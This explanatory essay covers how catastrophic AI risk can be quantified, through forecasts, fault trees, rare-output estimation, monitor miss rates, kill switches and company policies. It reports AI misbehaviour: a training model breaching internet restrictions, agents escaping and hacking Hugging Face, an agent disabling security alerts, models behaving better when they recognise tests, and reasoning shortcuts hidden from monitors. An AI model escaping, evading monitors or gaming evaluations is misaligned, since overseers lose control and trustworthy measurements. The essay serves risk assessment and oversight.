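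The institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high, and the debate did little to narrow the gap.

Whether that gap matters depends on the limit. Spread evenly over the 78 years, 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 per year, and 3% is about 1 in 2,600. Stuart Russell's looser limit for extinction was 1 in 100 million per year. Even the less worried group's estimate is about 5,000 times higher than that, so both groups would reach the same decision. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 per year, their disagreement would matter, because the lower estimate would meet it and the higher one would not.

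### How accurate have the forecasters been?

Nobody can check the extinction forecasts, but the tournament also included questions about the next few years. When the institute scored these in 2025, neither group was clearly more accurate. Both had underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, and it happened in 2025. People who did well on the short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than the rest, so we can't use the scores to tell which group's long-term forecasts to believe.

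The biorisk study had the same problem. Most of its experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model already did when the institute arranged a test.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored a year and a half of forecasts about AI and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public did worst. AI experts were closer, and only the leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

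These are mistakes about speed, and someone can be wrong about how fast AI improves but right about how dangerous it is. A forecast such as "3% by 2100" mixes the two, so forecasters who expect slow progress will tend to put too little of the risk in the next few years. Questions that assume a given ability avoid this problem. AI matched the virologists early, which changed when the experts' figure of 1.5% applied but did not make it wrong. SaferAI's questions have the same advantage because they are about what follows if an AI can solve a particular task, not when it will be able to.

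Good scores on ordinary questions are weak evidence that a forecaster's very small probabilities are accurate. By the rule of three, a forecaster who gives many events a 1 in 1,000 chance each needs about 3,000 such forecasts, with none of the events occurring, to support that figure. No one has such a record for catastrophes, and supporting a ceiling of one in a million would take a record a thousand times longer.

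### Is it worth splitting the question?

If experts can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe, it isn't obvious why they should do better at estimating the chance of each of ten steps leading to it. Errors in the steps can also compound. Suppose an expert overestimates each of the ten probabilities in the ransomware table by a tenth, for example giving 66% instead of 60%. The product is then 2.6 times too high. Independent errors would partly cancel, typically leaving the product off by only about a third, but one person's errors are unlikely to be independent.

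According to Murray and colleagues, an expert who estimates a whole attack draws on a general sense of how often such attacks work, including by routes nobody has written down. Splitting the attack forces the analyst to choose particular routes and leave the others out of the estimate. Two experts may also picture different routes when they answer the same narrow question, so that the product of their answers describes no attack that could take place. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step when data exist for the whole step but not for its parts. Several participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that extra detail was worth having with the data available, since it can make a result look more accurate than it is.

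The main defence of splitting is that other people can check the work. In the ransomware study, for example, Murray and colleagues explain how they estimated the number of attacks a gang attempts each year. They started with records suggesting three or four successful attacks a year, treated this as a figure per person, multiplied it by 10 for a ten-person gang, and divided by an assumed 10% chance of success to get 350 attempts. But most of the records count successes per "affiliate", a word the study elsewhere uses for a whole gang. On that reading, a gang makes about 35 attempts a year. The success rates of two convicted individual affiliates support the first reading, and the researchers ultimately gave more weight to a separate estimate of what a gang has time to do. Still, a reader can see the possible tenfold error and argue about it, which would be impossible if an expert had simply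 said "$4 million a year".

There is also some evidence that reviewers notice bad inputs. Murray and colleagues gave one of their cybersecurity reviewers a model with 12 probabilities, having falsified 3 of them and the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. But this was a single reviewer in a field with plenty of data, and the researchers admit that seeing a finished model may bias a reviewer towards it.

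Splitting also produces predictions that can be tested well before a catastrophe. One of SaferAI's models predicts a rise in ransomware attacks per gang, large enough for security firms to see, once AI can solve every task in BountyBench. If AI reaches that level and the rise doesn't come, something in the model is wrong. The researchers also plan to publish predictions before running experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out attacks. Attributing a change in crime to AI will be hard because defenders and criminals are changing at the same time, but this is a much better test than waiting until 2100.

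Splitting a risk into steps and estimating each one seems worthwhile where people know more about the steps than about the overall risk. That is true of ransomware, where surveys show how often criminals get in through unpatched software and how often victims pay. It is much less true of losing control of an AI system, which has no baseline and whose steps are as unfamiliar as the outcome. There, separate estimates mostly make it easier to see what an expert believes. Asking the same experts to estimate the total directly would take little effort, and a large gap between that estimate and the one calculated from the steps would show that at least one was wrong.

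### Language models as simulated experts

One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field in question, and such people are scarce, so SaferAI used a language model for the other eight scenarios. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary experts, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and asked for an estimate from each. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

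Human and simulated experts answered the same questions about the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance that a step succeeds were within 6% of the humans' on average and always within 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Errors like that also multiply, so if the estimates of the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the loss per attack were all 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimate of how much AI raised the total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

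The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, although they had been told that it could do everything the weaker one could. Unlike the simulated experts, the humans became less certain as they considered abilities that no AI had yet shown. In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues say this was partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline.

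None of this proves that the human experts were right. They disagreed with one another, and Jackson and colleagues point out that a simulated expert can be coherent and close to the human average without being accurate. Agreement among five experts simulated by one model adds little confidence, because it is closer to asking one expert five times. If the simulated estimates are too low, a developer who relied on them could conclude that its system's risk was under a ceiling when it was actually above it.

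Using a language model to estimate the risk is also circular, because the model is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. Blind spots that the two share would not show up in the estimate. The problem could grow as models become more capable and better at recognising that they are taking part in a safety assessment. Jackson and colleagues worry that the models' answers might then be strategically biased, which would be very hard to detect for events with no record to check against. Because human experts are scarce, they would still use simulated ones, but with human oversight and much more thorough testing. One option is to score the same model on thousands of questions that have since been settled, a test that would exhaust a human expert but is feasible for a language model. That would show how well the model forecasts ordinary events, but not whether it gives honest answers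 about systems like itself.

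## What can be checked on AI systems without a fault tree?

Developers can measure parts of an AI system's behaviour without asking human or simulated experts. For example, they can estimate how often a model gives a dangerous answer, how often a monitor misses bad behaviour, and how long it takes to stop a model. Each measurement covers only part of the path to a catastrophe, and checks closer to the catastrophe depend more on assumptions.

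### Estimating outputs too rare to see

ChatGPT reportedly handles 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, an output with a one in a million chance per message would appear about 2,500 times a day, yet testers who read 1,000 answers would almost certainly miss it.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate the probability of outputs that are too rare to measure with a limited number of runs. They fed very small language models random strings of words or code and asked how often a particular word would be the model's top choice for the next word. They picked words with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and found the true values by running about 4 billion inputs. Each estimation method got only about 65,000 runs.

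One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distorted distribution that makes the target word more likely, then corrects for the distortion. If the distortion makes an input 1,000 times more common, each appearance counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The other approach used the numbers a model computes internally just before it chooses a word. Wu and Hilton split each set of numbers into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which can turn 65,000 observations into about 4 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts vary independently, much as a simple fault tree assumes that two safeguards fail independently.

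Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports weaknesses in both on the same models. For the rarest words, importance sampling often found no input that produced the word and so estimated zero. The recombination method usually gave estimates that were too high.

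Their own method starts with typical internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target word, makes varied copies of them and repeats this in stages. If a tenth of the states pass each stage, nine stages reach a probability of one in a billion. The method relies on a fitted description of typical internal states, and that description can be wrong for extreme ones.

The best method depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored the errors. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method did better than the recombination method on two of the three models and tied on the third. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate. A regulator checking compliance with a ceiling should care more about underestimates, so the recombination method might be the better choice even though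 it is less accurate.

### Harmful answers from chat models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses a more relevant question for chat models, how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular request. Angell and colleagues tested 313 harmful requests on five models trained to refuse them. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer to each, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

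Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations that made it less likely to refuse. They sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

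Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer. Another model rewrote each request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. When asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of answering harmfully. For one of the rewrites, the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. The smaller figure is hard to trust, since 10,000 brute-force samples can't confirm probabilities much below 1 in 10,000. Still, the rate for one wording is a poor predictor of the rate for another.

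A newer method uses only the original model, without building an unsafe version. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have the model write many answers at once, pausing at intervals. At each pause, a program copies unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards harm and drops some of the others. The copies split the original answer's weight equally, so ten copies of an answer with a weight of 1 in 100 have a weight of 1 in 1,000 each. The total weight of the harmful answers at the end is the estimated probability of a harmful answer.

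Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, however badly the program guesses which answers are promising. A single unbiased estimate can still be misleading. If testers sample 1,000 answers in the ordinary way to look for a one in a million event, they will get an estimate of zero about 999 times out of 1,000. The other time they will get 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times too high.

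These estimates are the firmest available for AI because researchers can check the larger ones by brute force. Producing them requires access to the model's internals, so an outside assessor depends on the developer's cooperation. It also requires a judge, usually another AI model, to decide which answers are harmful. Researchers have tested the methods mostly on small models giving one reply to one message. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, a February 2026 paper, describes the field as "still in its infancy".

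### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer also needs to know what will happen across all the requests that users send, most of which nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, started by estimating, for each request in a small test set, the probability that the model would respond with the unwanted behaviour. They then looked only at the riskiest requests and found that the risk grew in a regular way as the set got larger. The riskiest request among n has a probability of roughly

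p(n) = exp(−C × n^(−k))

Jones and colleagues fit the constants C and k to the ten riskiest requests in the test set. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Under this formula, each further tenfold increase in requests replaces the probability with its square root, so the riskiest of 10,000 requests would have about a 3% chance and the riskiest of 100,000 about 18%.

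They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by far more than that. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests, including the harmless ones.

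The forecasts did better in a smaller, more realistic test, where the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. In three quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, and think that forecasting for billions of requests needs only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 requests to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and a pattern that holds over a factor of 1,000 might not hold that far.

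Estimates from testing also depend on test requests and real requests coming from the same mix. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures will report 94% accuracy, and one with the opposite mix will report 86%, though neither has made a mistake. A developer can test with last month's mix of requests, but attackers can change their requests once they learn what works.

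This method estimates the probability that a specified behaviour will appear at least once in a deployment of a given size. It can support a limit such as "at most a 1% chance that any of the next million requests gets working instructions for this poison". It does not estimate how likely anyone is to use the instructions or how many people would die.

### Limits on the safeguards

Core damage frequency is the best-known surrogate measure in the older industries. Engineers can estimate it from the equipment they control, and the NRC can relate it to deaths because it puts the chance that core damage causes a given nearby resident to die of cancer at 4 in 1,000.

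Developers could set similar limits on the safeguards around their AI systems. These could cover the share of dangerous actions that a monitor misses, the share of activity that it watches, and the time needed to stop a model.

The miss rate is the easiest of these to interpret. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had pursued misaligned actions and found that its new safeguards caught considerably more of them. It judged the remaining misses low-severity. A regulator would also want to know how many serious cases the set contained. If there were 50 and the safeguards caught them all, their miss rate on similar cases could still be as high as about 6%, using the rule of three at 95% confidence.

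OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors its frontier models "across most internal and external deployment settings", including every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. "Most" is too vague for a ceiling, because even small gaps in coverage can matter more than the monitor's accuracy. If a monitor watches 95% of activity and misses 1 in 1,000 of the dangerous actions it sees, about 5.1% of all dangerous actions go unnoticed. A monitor ten times better would lower that only to about 5.0%.

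For the third measure, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Every research job gets an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. The agent can't ignore an order to stop, because the software stops producing its next words. OpenAI also designed the system to stop model output if Control Room fails, which engineers can test by switching Control Room off. This design resembles the weak link in a nuclear weapon, which fails in a way that leaves the weapon harmless.

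The 35 seconds start only when the stop instruction arrives. In September 2026 a model in training found a way through OpenAI's internet restrictions. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether they should stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Control Room would have made the shutdown itself faster, but people would still have had to decide to stop the run.

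Stopping a model's output also doesn't undo what the model has already done. A program that an agent launched on another company's computer could keep running. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room or figures for how often it has stopped jobs.

How fast a response must be depends on the attack. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face hack with its new monitors, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. With that much time, it would hardly matter whether stopping the agents took 35 seconds or two hours. But an attack that needed only ten minutes would be over before an alert that took 30.

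All three measures lack an equivalent of the NRC's 4 in 1,000. Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is after a monitor misses a dangerous action. Touzet and colleagues similarly call capability scores inputs to a risk model, not its output. A limit on a safeguard's miss rate is still worth having because lowering the rate should reduce the risk, but meeting the limit doesn't show that the risk is below a particular number.

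### Learning from near misses

Nuclear regulators also estimate accident rates from events that could have become accidents. Since 1979 the NRC has run a programme that looks for "accident sequence precursors". An analyst takes an event such as a failed pump, marks the pump as broken in the plant's risk model, and calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to core damage. The event counts as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million.

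Adding up each precursor's chance of ending in core damage, then dividing by the reactor-years of operation, gives an estimate of the accident rate. If plants run for 1,000 reactor-years and have 50 precursors, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage, the expected number of accidents is 0.05, or 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The regulator can make this estimate without waiting for a core melt.

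The first such study, by Minarick and Kukielka in 1982, covered American plants from 1969 to 1979. It estimated the rate of severe core damage at about 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, far above the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 0.05 per 1,000. Nuclear industry reviewers thought the new estimate was much too high. The disagreement was largely about how close each event had come to severe core damage, which the analysts had to work out from a model of the plant.

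AI companies have now had incidents that look like precursors. In the September incident, the network barrier failed, the monitor worked, the automatic stop failed and a person eventually stepped in. OpenAI has also disclosed that an agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications. These events clearly moved in a dangerous direction, but nobody has a model for calculating a probability of catastrophe from them, as analysts have for a broken pump.

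Incident reporting could supply much of the data a risk model would need. Companies would have to report events that their safeguards caught, because these are the most common and show which barriers work. Each report would need to say which safeguards held, which failed and how much time was left. It would also need a denominator for calculating a rate, such as the number of hours that agents with similar access had run. A shared definition of a reportable event would stop one company from looking safer than another because it reports less.

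Better monitoring will raise the count of near misses at first, even if the models are no more dangerous. The count alone also gives very little information about catastrophes. If twenty near misses occur without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in seven leads to one. Showing that a system meets a ceiling requires evidence that the fraction is thousands or millions of times smaller, which would have to come from understanding the remaining barriers.

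### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes another proposal, which is to prove that an AI system is safe using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model. The proof could show, for example, that the chance of an unacceptable effect is at most one in a million.

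This is the only check here that could produce a number small enough to meet a ceiling without a huge number of tests, but the number holds only inside the world model. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same concern about software proofs in 1993, and the problem is harder when a system's surroundings include people and other AI systems.

OpenAI's September incident shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a verifier had proved that an AI model with no internet connection could not contact an outside computer. The proof would have been valid, but its world model would have left out the misconfigured part of the network that gave the AI a connection.

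Ord and colleagues' point about flawed arguments therefore also applies to proofs. Reducing the chance that the world model omits a route to catastrophe requires evidence about the world model, not further work on the proof, and for catastrophes such evidence is as scarce as it is for a fault tree.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models to be imperfect and want them to represent their own uncertainty. A model that allows for a range of outcomes is less likely to be wrong but supports a weaker guarantee. Critics can also look for what a written world model leaves out, which they can't easily do when the assumptions are hidden inside a neural network.

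The proposal looks most useful for narrow systems. An AI that controls part of a power grid acts through a few known switches, and engineers can compare a model of the grid with decades of records. A general-purpose assistant acts mostly by talking to people, so its world model would have to predict what those people do next. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they compared combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of the remaining risk. They want the AI industry to do the same, but think this will require systems whose workings are easier to verify than those of current models.

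### When testing changes the behaviour

All the measured rates above assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* discusses models that recognise a test and adjust to what they think the testers want. It reports that models which often reason about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests gave too high a failure rate for those models. The more common worry is that a model will behave better in tests, which would make its measured failure rate too low.

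Models that scored better in OpenAI's tests tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models. But the rates they gave were inaccurate, and checking whether a model stays under a ceiling requires an accurate rate.

An upper bound on a model's failure rate can be far too low if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 30,000 tests, which would normally support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If it recognised 99% of the tests and behaved well only because of that, just 300 tests would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the bound would be 1 in 100. Testers rarely know what share of tests a model recognises, and that share is likely to change with each generation of models. OpenAI says that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation may be easy for the next to recognise.

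Training can also make monitors that read a model's written reasoning less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's reasoning during training. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

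A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned, and no others, would therefore have gone from missing about one in nine shortcuts to missing more than one in three. It would also have raised far fewer alarms, which would have looked like an improvement. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. It also means that a miss rate measured before a change in training may be wrong afterwards, even if the monitor is unchanged.

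### A budget for three safeguards

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of one catastrophe, defined as at least a million deaths, per million years from one developer's internal AI agents. The developer assumes that its agents will make ten serious attempts a year to break out and attack outside systems. It then divides the allowed risk among three safeguards: monitoring coverage, the monitor's accuracy and the speed of stopping a job.

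| Link in the chain | Allowance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents make serious attempts | 10 per year | **Judgement**, helped by incident counts |
| An attempt happens where no monitor is running | 2 in 10,000 | Logs of every job |
| The monitor misses it | 5 in 10,000 | 6,000 staged attempts without a miss |
| The alert comes, but the job stops too late | 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 drills without a late stop |
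| An attempt that gets through causes the catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | **Judgement** |

Any one of the three safeguard failures lets an attempt through, so the developer adds their probabilities and gets 1 in 1,000. Adding them doesn't require the failures to be independent. Ten attempts a year, multiplied by 1 in 1,000 and then by 1 in 10,000, gives one catastrophe in a million years.

The middle three rows are demanding but feasible, because software could run most of the staged attempts and drills, though they still require some judgement. The share of activity that goes unmonitored can be calculated from the logs, but agents might make more of their attempts there if they could tell where the monitors were. The staged attempts have to resemble real ones closely enough that the agents don't notice the difference. Someone must also decide how late a stop can acceptably be, which depends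 on how quickly an attack could do serious damage. A single late stop during the drills would raise the number of drills needed from 10,000 to nearly 16,000.

The last row matters most and has the least evidence behind it. An agent that escapes might only copy some test answers, or it might do much worse, and there is no record of how often each would happen. If 1 in 100 escapes led to catastrophe, the developer would be 100 times over the ceiling even though all three safeguards had passed their tests. To make up for that, the safeguards would have to be 100 times better, and the developer would need 600,000 staged attempts and a million drills to show it. Getting from ten attempts a year to one catastrophe in a million years takes a reduction of seven orders of magnitude, and in this budget three of those are based on tests and four on judgement.

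## What do companies and laws require today?

The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York set no numerical limit on how often an AI catastrophe may happen, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set itself one. The California and New York laws define how severe an event must be for the law to cover it, and the European rules require developers to choose their own criteria. The two companies mostly set capability thresholds and describe the remaining risk in words.

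### Europe: every developer sets its own limit

The EU's AI Act defines risk as safety engineers do, by probability and severity, and requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed.

Signatories to the Code promise to model how each risk could lead to harm and then "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The Code gives three examples: a verbal score such as "moderate", a grid that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and a grid of percentages against damage in euros, with the letters X and Y in place of the numbers.

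To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a company that has signed the Code divides it into tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities". The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company adds a safety margin for uncertainty and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. The Code requires a limit but lets the company choose it.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It would have a clear case against a signatory that set no measurable tiers, or that broke its own criteria by releasing a model. A company with lenient tiers would be harder to challenge, because the Code calls for companies to justify their tiers but includes no figure to judge them by.

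### California and New York: how bad, but not how often

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines the event more precisely. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

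The law sets a level of damage on Kaplan and Garrick's curve of frequency against damage, but not a frequency. Whether a large developer put the chance of that damage at one in a million or one in 100, it would have to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and summarise its assessments of the risk from internal use. A court might one day decide that a one in a million chance is not "material", but these main duties don't depend on that.

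SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. This rule could matter a lot if developers published probabilities, because when a developer says only that its risk is "very low", a prosecutor would first have to establish what the words meant.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill set no maximum frequency for such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers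 72 hours to report an incident.

A federal law could replace parts of both. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's report that month, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This puts the burden of proof on the government, while *Affirmative safety* and Russell would put it on the developer. The test would also be hard to meet for a danger with no record of past cases. The bill would override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

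### Anthropic's policy: a strong argument

Anthropic rewrote its voluntary safety policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its models at an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own.

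Anthropic's recommendations start from capability thresholds. For example, once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, its developer "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with it. For AI systems that companies rely on heavily, the argument has to show that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic does not attach a number to "strong", "significantly" or "substantially". It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and covers definitions such as California's in separate documents.

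Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does contain numbers. It would be met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI had plausibly caused progress to double in speed, so that two years of ordinary progress took one. If the effective computing behind models ordinarily grew 9-fold each year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled speed. An outsider with good data could roughly check whether progress had doubled in speed, but Anthropic doesn't say how likely a catastrophe would be if it had.

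Anthropic can also change its thresholds. The one for new kinds of biological weapon used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, but since May 2026 it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic now thinks its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but an outsider who thought the models had reached the old threshold can no longer cite that as a breach.

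The firmest commitment is that Anthropic will delay development if it has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Those conditions may never be met. If they are, the delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, but the commitment lapses once Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

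In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that a policy built on flexible arguments, which the company can rewrite at any time, ultimately depends on trust. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, is more favourable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that nobody will follow. It also values the new reports that Anthropic has to publish, but notes that these still rely largely on self-reporting.

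### Risk in words

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that these reports "quantify risk". What they contain is a verbal rating for each of several threats. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February gave four:

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Very low |
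| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Presumably "very low" means slightly less risk than "very low but not negligible", but Anthropic doesn't say how much less, or over what period the ratings apply. The February report says that sabotage matters most if it could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and gives a 50% proportional increase as an example. How much risk that adds depends on the starting likelihood. If it were 1 in 1,000, a 50% increase would add 1 in 2,000. If it were 10%, the increase would add five percentage points, a hundred times as much.

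Anthropic's ratings for sabotage and misalignment can keep the same wording even when the risk rises. In a pilot report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from Anthropic's models "very low, but not fully negligible". The February 2026 rating was almost the same. In April, Anthropic assessed a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and called the risk very low but higher than before. In August it raised the rating to "low". These ratings show that the risk rose on at least two occasions, but not whether it rose by 10% or a hundredfold.

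### The August 2026 calculation

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August contains the company's most detailed published argument of this kind. It covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, Model 2, that Anthropic uses only internally. The report lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as hiding weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, or copying itself to outside computers. It then divides misalignment into three kinds: known misalignment; possible unknown misalignment that is pervasive, which would show up across a wide range of situations; and possible unknown misalignment that is context-dependent, which would appear so rarely that tests could miss it.

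For each kind, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The total is the sum over the three kinds. This has the same structure as a small fault tree, with AND gates inside each kind and an OR gate joining them, except that the inputs are words instead of numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
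|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, rated together with harm | (see left) | Low |

The first probability is high because Anthropic has already seen its models misbehave. Anthropic argues that it would probably have noticed the second kind. The last column inverts Anthropic's wording, which is that harm is "likely" to be mitigated, or "somewhat likely" for pervasive misalignment.

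Multiplying probabilities that are stated in words gives very loose results. The UN's climate panel uses a fixed scale in which "very unlikely" means a probability of up to 10%. Suppose a reader applies that scale to the middle row, takes "somewhat likely" to mean a 60% chance of stopping the harm, and assumes that pervasive misalignment would otherwise be certain to cause a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe could then be as high as 4%. Another reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 10,000 and assume that Anthropic would stop the harm nine times out of ten, which gives 1 in 100,000. Both readings fit the report, but their results differ by a factor of 4,000.

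Mowshowitz, who went through the whole argument in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. He also found an inconsistency in the ratings. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which it treats separately from the three kinds above, as "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it must be at least "low", yet Anthropic says its arguments probably still support "very low".

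The terms also share a cause of error. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks people use to oversee them. Much of the other evidence comes from checks that found nothing alarming, which is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden a problem. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this first one were false. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice trouble as reliably as it thinks, since it ran 141,006 evaluations with unintended internet access and found out only through a later review.

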